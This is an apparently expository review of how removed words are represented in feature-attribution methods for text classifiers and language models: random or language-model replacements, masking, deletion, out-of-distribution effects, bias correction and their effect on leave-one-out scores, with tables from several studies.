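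When Berman and colleagues zeroed every token, they expected the classifier to give all classes roughly equal probabilities, but it didn't. The transformer had turned the zeros into non-zero vectors, and the classifier averages the final vectors of all positions. The researchers had to apply the mask again to the transformer's output, just before the averaging. They report that classifiers that use only the [CLS] vector don't need this second masking.

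## Substituting a randomly drawn word

Random replacement puts a real word in the gap, runs the model, repeats this with other words, and averages the model's outputs rather than the word embeddings.

Let q(w) be the probability of drawing the word w. Then

f(x with token i removed) = Σ_w q(w) · f(x with w in place of token i)

The full sum needs a model run for every word in the vocabulary, so in practice one draws K words and averages over those:

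estimate = (1/K) · Σₖ f(x with wₖ in place of token i)

Leave-one-out subtracts this estimate from f(x). A score of zero means that the prediction with the original word is about the same as the average prediction with randomly drawn words, though the word may still affect the prediction.

The method uses only embeddings of real tokens and, like deletion, needs no access to the model's internals. It also keeps the text the same length if the drawn word has as many tokens as the original. But most of the altered sentences are nonsense, as when "carpet" replaces "superb", and the drawn words have meanings of their own.

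### Which words to draw

The simplest choice is to draw uniformly from the vocabulary, which makes "the" and a rare surname equally likely. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 items, including special tokens, word fragments and nearly a thousand reserved entries that ordinary text never uses. Excluding the reserved entries makes sense because their embeddings have had almost no training.

One can also draw words in proportion to their frequency in the training data. About 6% of the draws are then "the", and many others are function words or punctuation marks. These carry little sentiment, but they often break the grammar, as in "The acting is of but the plot is thin".

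Drawing words of the same part of speech keeps the grammar mostly intact. For example, "superb" might become "Norwegian" or "wooden". But adjectives in film reviews are often judgments, so the drawn adjectives probably influence a sentiment classifier more than function words would. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a Captum tutorial that narrows the choice further by replacing a place name with other place names. The post notes that this avoids implausible sentences but changes the interpretation. The score for "Palm Coast" then measures the effect of naming that place instead of another, not the effect of naming a place at all.

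Kim and colleagues tried drawing replacement words uniformly and by frequency on a BERT sentiment classifier. They found the explanations from uniform draws inaccurate and those from frequency-based draws slightly clearer but still misleading. This evidence is weak because they showed only example sentences and judged the explanations by whether the highlighted words looked important to a person, even though a classifier may rely on words that look unimportant.

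Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, replaces each removed word with the word at the same position in another, randomly chosen training text. When a Shapley method removes several words, the replacements can form a phrase. In one example, the altered input keeps "most new movies have" and takes its ending from "a technical triumph and an extraordinary bore", producing "most new movies have an extraordinary bore", which is nearly fluent and clearly negative.

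### Drawn words bring their own evidence

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and we remove a word that has no bearing on the sentiment. If 95% of the drawn words leave the probability at 0.9, but 5% are so negative that they lower it to 0.2, the average is

0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.865

The neutral word therefore gets a score of 0.035. Randomly drawn words of praise can't offset this, because they can raise the probability by at most 0.1. Neutral words tend to score above zero whenever the classifier is confident.

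A single replacement word can greatly change the model's prediction. When Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." with "a", the probability of "positive" hardly changed, remaining at 0.977. When they used "not" instead, it fell to 0.457.

A drawn "awful" probably does more damage after "The acting is" than in place of the first "The", so random draws could change the ranking of the words, whereas raising every word's score by the same 0.035 would not. The problem also grows with the number of removed words. A sufficiency test that keeps only "acting" and "superb" draws seven words, and if each has a 5% chance of being strongly negative, about 30% of the altered inputs contain at least one strongly negative word.

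Fluent replacements can cause the same problem. Lu explains why a BERT classifier labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One step in scoring "plot" compares two inputs, one with "plot" and one with "practice", after a language model has replaced "confusing" with "brief" in both. The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, and "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. "Plot" therefore seems to lower the probability of a negative label by 0.48, but much of this difference may be due to "practice".

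Lu argues that a good replacement should tell the classifier nothing about the label. He therefore runs the classifier on each drawn word by itself and gives the draw a weight:

weight = entropy of the classifier's output / log₂(number of labels)

The weight is 1 if the classifier, given the word alone, assigns every label the same probability, and 0 if it assigns one label a probability of 1. A word rated 0.9 positive gets a weight of 0.47. In Lu's tests, the weighting always improved the ranking of the words.

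The formula multiplies each output by its weight but doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. An output of 0.9 with a weight of 0.47 counts as only 0.42, which raises the score of the removed word. Dividing by the sum would avoid this. Lu's tests depend only on the ranking, so they would not reveal a rise that affected all words equally.

### The cost of noise

Two people who explain the same prediction with different random draws will get different scores. If the outputs have a standard deviation of s between draws, the standard error of the average is

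standard error = s / √K

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the standard error of their average is 0.06 with 10 draws and 0.02 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Ten draws are enough to show that a word with a score of 0.55 matters, but not to distinguish a score of 0.035 from zero.

The standard error also understates how uneven small samples are. In the example with 5% harmful words, ten draws contain no harmful word about 60% of the time, and the neutral word scores exactly zero. They contain one harmful word 32% of the time, and the score is 0.07, so ten draws can never give the true average score of 0.035.

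Drawing 100 replacements for each word of a nine-word sentence takes 900 model runs, while using a mask token takes nine. For a review of 388 tokens, the draws take 38,800 runs. Methods that already average over many altered texts can draw new words for each text without extra runs. Lu, for example, used 1,000 samples for his Shapley values.

### Likely words instead of random ones

Marginalization uses the same average, but q(w) is now the probability that a language model gives to w in that context. If the language model gives the original word a probability of p, then

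score = (1 − p) · (f(x) − average output with the other words)

The score can't exceed 1 − p, however much the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word can score at most 0.0003. They replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

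BERT's top prediction was the original word for about half or more of the words, with an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. This caps a typical score for such a word below 0.2. Random replacement rarely returns the original word. A uniform draw from BERT's vocabulary does so about once in 30,000 draws, and even "the" keeps 94% of its score when words are drawn by frequency.

The score also depends on the language model that fills the gap. When Kim and colleagues trained this model further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier was the same.

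Pham and colleagues found no evidence that marginalization beats leave-one-out with deletion. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every film review in the training and test data and trained five new classifiers. Accuracy should fall most when the attribution method has given the most useful words the highest scores. It was 74.59% with the deletion scores, 76.22% with marginalization and 89.22% when they removed random words. Five further comparisons, with more words removed or with BERT filling the gaps, showed no significant difference. Deletion scores also agreed better with the words people had highlighted, on all three datasets.

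The results for LIME were different. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's altered texts with BERT's best guesses and repeated the retraining test. The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy, where lower is better.

| Share of words removed | LIME with deletion | LIME with BERT's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51% | 73.99% |
| 20% | 75.30% | 72.22% |
| 30% | 77.45% | 70.82% |

LIME removes about half of the words at once, so filling the gaps can make more difference. The fillings did not improve agreement with human highlights, though, and the F1 score fell slightly from 0.568 to 0.557. Pham and colleagues didn't try random words in LIME, so the gain could come from more fluent texts or simply from preserving the text's length and word positions.

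Lu compared random words with a language model's guesses, for Shapley values on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Fluency evidently doesn't guarantee better attributions. On BERT, random words gave better rankings for two sets of reviews and for pairs of sentences. The guesses did better on requests to a voice assistant and on newsgroup posts, but only with Lu's weighting. His tests replaced the highest-ranked words with padding, so they share the problems of visible padding, although he reports similar results with deletion.

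### ReAGent

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted replacement to generative models. The ReAGent method scores the tokens of a prompt by their effect on one generated token, such as "Nashville" after a text that mentions Tennessee. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

ReAGent starts with random scores. At each step, it picks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, replaces them with guesses from the language model RoBERTa, and measures the fall d in the probability of "Nashville". It then updates a running score for every token:

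replaced tokens: score + log((1 + d) / (1 − d))

all other tokens: score − log((1 + d) / (1 − d))

If the probability of "Nashville" falls by 0.4, the replaced tokens' scores rise by 0.85 and the other tokens' scores fall by 0.85. Over many steps, "Tennessee" should gain more than the irrelevant tokens replaced at the same time. The method stops when it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and the model still ranks "Nashville" among its three most likely next tokens. A softmax then turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to one. ReAGent's final scores therefore show relative importance, but not how far the probability would fall without a token or whether a token made "Nashville" less likely.

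Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. It did better than seven other attribution methods in most comparisons. They also tried replacing RoBERTa's guesses with random words from the vocabulary and with random words of the same part of speech. They measured versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in which higher scores are better.

| Replacement | Average number of steps | Models with the best comprehensiveness | Models with the best sufficiency |
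|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's guesses | 108 to 364 | 0 | 1 |
| Random words | 3,126 to 4,878 | 6 | 2 |
| Random words of the same part of speech | 1,554 to 2,810 | 0 | 3 |

Zhao and Shan say that the two alternatives perform poorly, but the table supports this only for speed. Random words had the best comprehensiveness on all six models, and on one model they scored 5.58, compared with 2.27 for RoBERTa's guesses, on a logarithmic scale. Some of this advantage may come from the extra steps, since more steps average over more altered prompts. On the largest OPT model, the random version nearly always ran close to the limit of 5,000 steps, so it probably often failed to meet the stopping rule. The measures set parts of the embeddings to zero, so they don't directly favour any of the three kinds of replacement.

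### Few direct comparisons with masking or deletion

Few studies compare random words directly with a mask token or deletion. Lu and ReAGent compare them only with a language model's guesses, and Hase and colleagues tested five options, none of which used random words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation results depend on whether tokens are masked or replaced, but uses only replacement.

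*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), whose current version tests models from 2026, directly compares ways to represent an absent word. It asks language models to choose between two flights that differ in price and travel time, and uses Shapley values to divide the response among the words of the question. An underscore normally replaces each absent word. For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, Mohammadi repeated the analysis with an empty string, which amounts to deletion, and with random tokens.

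He was mainly interested in the share of total credit that went to prices and travel times. The median share over sixteen questions was 19.1% with underscores and between 19.4% and 23.3% in five analyses with random tokens. The scores of individual words changed much more. Only 71 to 75% of the 784 word scores had the same sign as with underscores, and the rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.65.

Each of the five analyses used a single random draw, so much of the disagreement could be noise that more draws would average out. The underscore is also ordinary punctuation, not a mask token the model was trained to treat as a hidden word. The comparison suggests that a summary over many words can stay about the same under a different removal option even when the scores of single words change, but it covers only one model and one type of question.

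## How unfamiliar the altered inputs are to the model

Every way of removing a word or token gives the model an input that differs somewhat from its training texts. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong as a result, and whether the difference spoils an explanation depends on the answer.

### Lost information or a strange input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) argued that when a model does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is lost information or unfamiliarity. They therefore removed the supposedly important features from the training data as well and trained a new model on what was left, so that the altered inputs would be familiar to it. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) object that this new model is not the one people wanted to explain,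 and that retraining takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct labels.

Hase and colleagues reject this doubt for a single trained model, on the grounds that the removal itself caused the fall. A classifier trained on masked reviews might have responded differently, but it would not be the classifier being explained.

This reply settles what caused the fall, but masking "superb" both removes a word and adds a symbol. If this lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, masking another word in the same model gives a rough estimate of how much of that 0.30 fall any masked word would have produced. If masking the first "The" lowers the probability by 0.25, most of the 0.30 probably has little to do with "superb". If it lowers the probability by only 0.01, the symbol seems harmless, at least in that position. The comma that got a high score from visible padding seems to have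 got it mostly because of the symbol. Part of the original worry therefore remains, although stating it doesn't require a second model.

### What readers expect from an explanation

Hase and colleagues argue that the real problem with explanations based on unfamiliar inputs is that they reflect influences readers don't expect. They name the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also name the model prior, the tendencies that the designer's choices build into the model before it sees any data.

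The claim about readers is plausible, but Hase and colleagues don't support it with a survey. By "people" they mean the typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, and they concede that groups will differ. A loan applicant probably doesn't care about random seeds, but an engineer who has to check a deployed classifier may want to know everything that affects it, including chance effects of training.

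The seed also affects explanations when every input is familiar. Hase and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained with different seeds behave differently even on ordinary texts. The effect is smaller on familiar inputs because the training loss penalises a run that strays too far on them, which it doesn't do for unfamiliar inputs like the lone mask in the dictionary example.

The inference from "unfamiliar" to "not determined by training" is weakest for models like BERT. Hase and colleagues count only the fine-tuning data as training data, but all fine-tuning runs of BERT start from the same pretrained weights. The seed changes the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the examples and some random noise during training, but not what the model learned about [MASK] in pretraining. Different runs may therefore agree about a review with one masked word much more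 than the dictionary example suggests, and that agreement would come from the pretraining data rather than the labelled reviews.

One could test this by fine-tuning a model with several seeds and giving the resulting classifiers the same altered texts. If they disagree much more about these than about the complete texts, the argument holds for that removal option. Hase and colleagues trained many models with different seeds, but used them to compare accuracy and left the influence of seed and prior on explanations to future work.

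### Five options with the same words missing

One experiment compared attention masking, the mask token, deletion, zero embeddings and marginalization. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, with ten seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens from other texts and measured how far accuracy fell. The texts averaged about 24 tokens, so removing 80% left about five.

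According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, each model was trained on 10,000 texts. For every test text, the researchers drew ten random selections of tokens to remove, ran the classifier on all ten altered versions, and used the most common label as the prediction. Marginalization was too slow for this, so they used only one selection per text and filled the gaps with ten samples from BERT, or from RoBERTa if the classifier was a RoBERTa model. In earlier tests, using up to 100 samples had not improved results.

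Accuracy fell least with attention masking and the mask token. The table shows the largest lead, in percentage points, that the better of the two had over the third-best option at any share of removed tokens.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.61 | 5.48 |
| SST-2 | 2.42 | 4.72 |

Some options did much worse than third-best. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points behind the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and marginalization was regularly more than 10 points behind the best option. Deletion was up to 4.72 points behind attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2. This equals the lead in the table, so deletion was apparently third-best there.

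These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Hase and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the texts and the ten trained models, and every p-value they report for the gaps in the table is below 0.001. Because they resampled the models, the ranking should also hold for further fine-tuning runs of BERT and RoBERTa on these tasks.

On SST-2, the mask token did better than deletion, even though deletion produces inputs more like the fine-tuning data. The SST-2 training texts average only 11.3 tokens, because many of them are phrases cut from longer sentences. A test sentence with half its words deleted is therefore about as long as a typical training text, and it contains only ordinary tokens. If [MASK] replaces those words instead, the sentence is twice the usual length and full of a symbol that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Deletion should have done better if familiarity depended only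 on fine-tuning, so the result suggests that pretraining still has a large effect on which inputs are familiar to the model.

### The handicap of marginalization

The gap of more than 10 points for marginalization is hard to interpret because of the vote over ten altered versions. When 80% of the tokens are missing, one version shows the classifier a fifth of the text. Ten independent selections together show about 89% of the tokens at least once:

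1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The vote therefore uses most of the text, while marginalization uses only a fifth of it. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels 70% of the possible selections from a review. A majority vote over ten selections would then be right about 90% of the time, if a coin toss decides ties. Voting lowers accuracy on reviews that the classifier gets wrong more often than right, but a useful classifier should have fewer of those. This difference in procedure may explain some, perhaps much, of marginalization's deficit.

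The vote affects the other four options equally, so their ranking is fair. But it hides erratic behaviour by the classifier. If the classifier outputs 0.95 for one altered version and 0.20 for another that is nearly the same, the vote can still produce the right label. LIME and Shapley methods use the probability for each altered text, so the erratic values would affect their scores.

### Does accuracy measure familiarity?

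Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for familiarity. They reason that if every option removes the same tokens, any difference in accuracy must come from how unfamiliar each option makes the input.

Marginalization complicates this reasoning. Its altered texts contain only plausible words in a plausible order, so they should look more like real reviews than any text with masks or gaps. But if only "the", "acting", "is", "but" and "thin" remain from a longer negative review, BERT has to fill in the rest, and it may well add praise. If it does, the classifier correctly labels this familiar kind of text as positive, which is wrong for the original review. Accuracy falls because the added words are false evidence, and random replacement would have the same problem.

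Pham and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they removed only one token. Replacing it with BERT's best guess reduced accuracy less than deleting it did. This may be because inventing fewer words introduces less false evidence.

Accuracy can also overstate how familiar the altered inputs are to the model. Leaving every word in place is the surest way to keep accuracy high, so an option that removes words incompletely gets some of the same benefit. If someone hid "superb" only from the second layer on, information about it would already have passed to the neighbouring words and would help the classifier find the right label. The resulting accuracy would make the input seem familiar to the model when the option had only failed to remove the word fully. The mask token doesn't leak information in this way, but it marks where a word is missing, and BERT was trained to predict such words.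 Some of the mask token's lead over deletion could come from good predictions.

Not all options lose the same information, either. Deletion removes both the tokens and any trace of where they stood. Deleting "good, and certainly" from "not good, and certainly dull" leaves "not dull", and the input no longer indicates that the two words were apart. Attention masking and the mask token preserve the gap between them.

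Accuracy is also as coarse a measure here as in the deletion tests of Pham and colleagues, because it registers only changes of label.

### Training on altered inputs

The best support for the accuracy measure comes from another part of the same study, where Hase and colleagues tested their remedy of training on altered inputs with further BERT models on SNLI. They added an altered copy of every text to each training batch, keeping a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens. They chose the tokens at random because running an explanation method on every training text would have taken far too long. They trained ten models with each removal option except marginalization, which was again too slow.

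After this training, accuracy on altered texts was up to 22.9 points higher, and the differences between the four options almost disappeared. The only significant difference reported was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed. A model can evidently learn to use the remaining words about equally well under all four options, so they must leave roughly the same usable information in the text. Most of the gaps between the options in ordinary models therefore came from how the models handled the altered inputs, not from what the inputs lacked. This result applies only to BERT on SNLI, where the lead over the third-best option was smallest to begin with, and does not cover marginalization.

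As in the dictionary example, such training also gives the output on an altered text a definite meaning, here the probability of each label given the remaining words. For "acting superb", the probability of a positive label is roughly the share of positive labels among reviews in which these words remain after random removal. This is close to the averaging over missing features that Covert and colleagues recommend, except that the model is trained to predict the correct label instead of having its own predictions averaged.

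Accuracy on complete texts fell only slightly. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten models on each dataset, with attention masking as the removal option.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | 68.96% | 67.76% |

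The average loss is 0.7 points, which is probably acceptable to someone who is about to train a classifier and knows that it will need explaining. Hase and colleagues recommend this kind of training, combined with attention masking, the mask token or deletion. For a model trained in the ordinary way, they recommend only attention masking or the mask token.

The copies used in training never kept more than half of their tokens, so they don't resemble the texts that leave-one-out produces. A nine-word review with one word masked falls between the complete texts and the half-empty ones that the model trained on. A model that handles both well would probably handle the cases in between, but the training doesn't cover them directly.

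### Comparing the model's internal vectors

Madsen and colleagues wanted evidence of familiarity that doesn't rely on accuracy. They tested only the mask token, using RoBERTa models on 16 classification datasets with five seeds each. Their version of the training leaves half of every batch unchanged and masks the other half. For each text in the masked half, it draws a new share of tokens to mask, between 0 and 100%, so the models also train on lightly masked texts. Performance on complete texts didn't suffer, but the models needed about twice as many passes over the data, and some runs on two artificial question-answering datasets failed to converge.

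The first check used texts in which every token was masked. Only the text's length remains, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. On average across the datasets, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models trained on masked texts matched it.

This check works better on datasets with unbalanced labels. In BoolQ, 62% of the questions have the same answer, so a model that always chose the other answer would score 38% and clearly fail. In SST-2, the more common label makes up 51% of the texts, so a model that gave every masked text the other label would score 49%. That would hardly count as failing, even if the model assigned that label a probability of 0.99. On balanced datasets with two labels, the check therefore gives little evidence about whether the model's output is neutral.

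For partly masked texts there is no such baseline, because nobody knows how well a model should do with, say, 40% of the words missing. Madsen and colleagues instead adapted a statistical test from computer vision, called MaSF, which asks whether a text produces unusual vectors inside the model. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of reference texts. For every dimension of the vectors in every layer, record the largest value that occurs at any position in each text. RoBERTa's smaller version has 12 layers with 768 dimensions, which gives 9,216 such values per text.
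2. Do the same for the text to be tested, and compare each value with those of the reference texts. If only 1% of the reference texts have a value as high, the p-value for that dimension is 0.01. Unusually low values count as well.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer, then across the layers, into one p-value for the text.
4. Combine the p-values of all the test texts. If the result is below 0.05, at least some of the texts are out-of-distribution.

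The combining is necessary because about 920 of 9,216 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, even for a perfectly ordinary text, since both the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of values count as unusual. Within a layer, MaSF uses Simes's method, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

combined value = minᵢ ( N · pᵢ / i )

For three p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the candidates are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the combined value is 0.03. One small p-value among three is still suspicious, but less so than it would be alone.

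The reference texts have to come from the same distribution as the training texts, so for the models trained on masked texts, Madsen and colleagues masked the reference texts in the same random way. In the test texts, they instead masked the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, 10% at a time, until every token was masked. The difference matters because a text with precisely its sentiment words masked could still be unfamiliar to a model trained on random masks.

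By this test, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only for the models trained on them. On BoolQ, though, masked texts also seemed fairly familiar to the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ's 7,542 training examples were too few to make the model forget the mask token. But MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, has only 2,934, and they don't name it as an exception. On bAbI-2, fully masked texts failed the test even after the special training, although the model's accuracy on them was fine. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts, hardly any of which were fully masked.

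The bAbI-2 result shows that MaSF can flag an input as unfamiliar even when the model handles it well. We should therefore interpret the result for ordinary models cautiously. If their reference texts contained no masks, as the logic of the test requires, a text with many masks was bound to produce different vectors, whether or not the model handled it sensibly. MaSF can also miss unfamiliar inputs, since it uses only the largest value in each dimension and ignores the output. As Madsen and colleagues stress, a test of this kind can reject the claim that an input is familiar but can never prove it.

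They also didn't apply the test to deletion, attention masking or zero embeddings, so the results don't show which removal option is most familiar to the model.

### A pull towards one answer

An unfamiliar input can also push a model towards a particular label. Suppose a mask lowers our sentiment classifier's logit for "positive" by 1, whichever word it replaces. The full review has a logit of 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. Without the push, masking "superb" would lower the probability to 0.60, and masking the first "The" would leave it at 0.90.

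| Masked word | Probability without the push | Score | Probability with the push | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Both words now score too high. The amounts differ because the same shift in the logit changes a probability less when it is near 0.90. In a negative review, that shift would make the scores too low.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call such a systematic distortion missingness bias. They measured it on images, tables and two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. For the exam questions, they replaced between 0 and 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS" and compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers with its answers to the complete questions. Their measure, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model chooses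 each answer as often as before. For example, if the original answers were spread evenly over four options and half of all answers then went to one option, the divergence would be about 0.14.

They also tried deletion, attention masking and fine-tuning on altered texts. The last row of the table shows their own method, which corrects the model's output.

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
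| "UNKWORDS" | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Fine-tuning on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Corrected output | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Attention masking caused the least skew of the three removal options on both datasets, although its lead on MedMCQA was modest. This agrees with the results of Hase and colleagues and was found on a newer model of a different type. However, "UNKWORDS" is a weak baseline, because Llama has never learned to treat it as a blank and its tokenizer presumably splits it into several tokens.

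A strong skew in the predicted labels doesn't always mean that something is wrong. If a model has almost no words left to go on, the best it can do is choose the most common label every time. That would pass the check that Madsen and colleagues ran on fully masked texts, but this measure would record a strong skew. A skew is better evidence of a problem when only a few words are missing.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the skew without changing the model itself. They take its logits z, one for each possible answer, and transform them:

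corrected logits = W z + b

With four possible answers, W contains 16 numbers and b contains four. They fit these 20 numbers on altered texts so that the corrected output predicts the answer the model gave to the complete text. In the sentiment example, adding 1 to the logit of "positive" would be enough. The shift in the output tends to grow with the number of missing words, so they fit a separate correction for each share of removed words and use the one whose share is closest to that of the altered text.

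The fitting has only one best solution, up to equivalent settings, so the random seed can't affect the correction much. At that solution, the loss no longer changes with b, which implies for every answer c that

average corrected probability of c on the altered texts = share of complete texts that the model answered with c

By construction, the method therefore removes any skew in the average probabilities on the texts used for fitting. The near-zero values in the table show that the skew also stays small on new texts, but not that the corrected output is right for any particular text. A model could score half of the altered reviews far too positively and the other half far too negatively and still show no skew on average. In the terms of Hase and colleagues, data now determine the average output on altered texts, but the differences between texts still depend on logits that training may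 never have determined.

Fine-tuning did poorly, making the skew on MedQA slightly worse, which seems to contradict the findings of Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues. But the comparison favours the correction, which had a separate version for each share of removed words, while a single fine-tuned model had to handle every share. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all shares usually did worse than fine-tuning. In further tests, mainly on tables, longer fine-tuning sometimes did better than the correction.

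The correction takes little compute and works with any model whose logits are available, but it needs many examples if there are many possible labels, so a generative model's full vocabulary would be difficult to handle. Sridhar and colleagues found better LIME and SHAP scores with the correction on brain scans, but it is less clear that it improves explanations of text. For text, they show selected exam questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. In one, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), which is a relevant symptom. They say that medical experts would have to check such examples, and that the scores need further tests of whether they reflect what the model does.

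## How the choice changes token attributions

An unfamiliar altered input can distort an attribution only through the output it produces, and for leave-one-out this effect is easy to isolate. Let A and B be two removal options:

score_A(i) = f(x) − f(x with token i removed by A)

score_B(i) = f(x) − f(x with token i removed by B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

score_A(i) − score_B(i) = f(x with token i removed by B) − f(x with token i removed by A)

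Subtracting one of a token's two scores from the other cancels the model's output on the original text, so the scores differ by exactly as much as the outputs on the two altered texts. In the earlier example, "superb" scored 0.55 under deletion and 0.30 under masking, and the altered outputs were 0.35 and 0.60. Both differences are 0.25, and they would be the same if the full review had a probability of 0.99.

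Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, write leave-one-out the same way and point out that its second term has no accurate definition, because a text with a token missing is incomplete. They give the scores for one film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending.", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled as negative. With deletion, the highest token score was 1, meaning that deleting one token took the probability of "negative" from about 1 to about 0. With the unknown token, the highest score was 0.35, so the probability stayed at about 0.65 or above whichever token was replaced. A single token therefore seems to decide the label only under deletion.

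### Scale, order and sign

Two sets of scores can differ in scale, in how they rank the tokens, or in sign. The table gives invented outputs for four words of "The acting is superb but the plot is thin". The model's output for the full sentence is a probability of 0.90.

| Word | Output after deletion | Score | Output after masking | Score | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
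| acting | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| but | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

"Superb" ranks first under both deletion and masking, but its score is much smaller under masking. "Acting" and "but" swap ranks. "Thin" counts against the positive label under deletion and slightly in favour of it under masking.

Every score subtracts an altered output from the same f(x), so ranking tokens from highest to lowest score is the same as ranking their altered outputs from lowest to highest. The sign of a score depends on whether the altered output is below or above f(x). If one option's scores are all twice another's, the order and signs are the same, but if they are all larger by 0.05, some signs may differ even though the order does not. The order changes only if the difference between the two options' scores varies enough from token to token.

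A change of scale matters when someone applies a fixed cut-off to the scores, but not when they only want to know the most important word. Pham and colleagues highlighted tokens above a threshold, and for the long MultiRC texts the best threshold was 0.05 for both deletion and marginalization. At that threshold, deletion highlighted 27% of the tokens and marginalization 6%, while people highlighted 16%. The average size of the scores was 0.09 with deletion and 0.02 with marginalization. The change doesn't show in many coloured displays. Harbecke and Alt's display, for example, gives each method's highest score the strongest colour, whether that score is 1 or 0.35.

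The sign of a token's score is least reliable when the model's prediction is confident. A probability can't exceed 1, so no token can score below f(x) − 1. If the model gives a review a probability of 0.98, the lowest possible score is −0.02, and a small difference between the outputs for two altered versions of the review is enough to turn it positive. Log-odds have no such limit, so they show more clearly which words oppose the prediction.

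The removal option also affects what a negative score means. Kim and colleagues report that marginalization gave "bit" a negative score in reviews that called a film a bit disappointing, while padding did not. Marginalization compares "bit" with the words BERT predicts in its place, such as "very", and "bit" softens the criticism relative to those words. Padding compares it with a symbol instead, so its score need not have the same sign.

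The comparison can also give a word's score a sign that looks wrong. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) explains why a classifier gave "good film, but very glum." a 0.98 probability of being positive. He drew 100 replacements for each word from BERT. For "glum", 26 of them were "bad", which lowered the probability to 0.003, and eight more were "dull" or "boring", with similar effects. The average output was therefore at most about 0.66, and "glum" scored at least 0.3 in favour of the positive label. The score correctly measures the effect of "glum" compared with likelier words, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of having a gloomy word in the review.

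*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* interprets negative scores similarly for generative models. It averages over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it in the prompt. A negative score means that the response would have been likelier, on average, with other tokens in that position. For example, the second half of "Passage" scored below zero in a prompt that began with that word. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" gave a more coherent answer, but this doesn't show what the model would do with no word there.

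### "The beautiful images and solemn words"

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, report a sentiment classifier's outputs for "The beautiful images and solemn words", an excerpt from a positive film review. They removed words one at a time, in order of importance according to integrated gradients, first by replacing them with the unknown token and then by deleting them. The table shows the score for "positive" in percent and how far it fell at each step.

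| Word removed | Output with unknown token | Fall | Output with deletion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | – | 99.1 | – |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 1.5 | 98.6 | 0.5 |
| images | 96.4 | 1.2 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 8.4 |
| All three together | | 27.4 | | 11.1 |

"Solemn" has about three times as much effect with the unknown token as with deletion. Its share of the total fall also changes from 90% to 76%. "Beautiful" and "images" swap places in the ranking.

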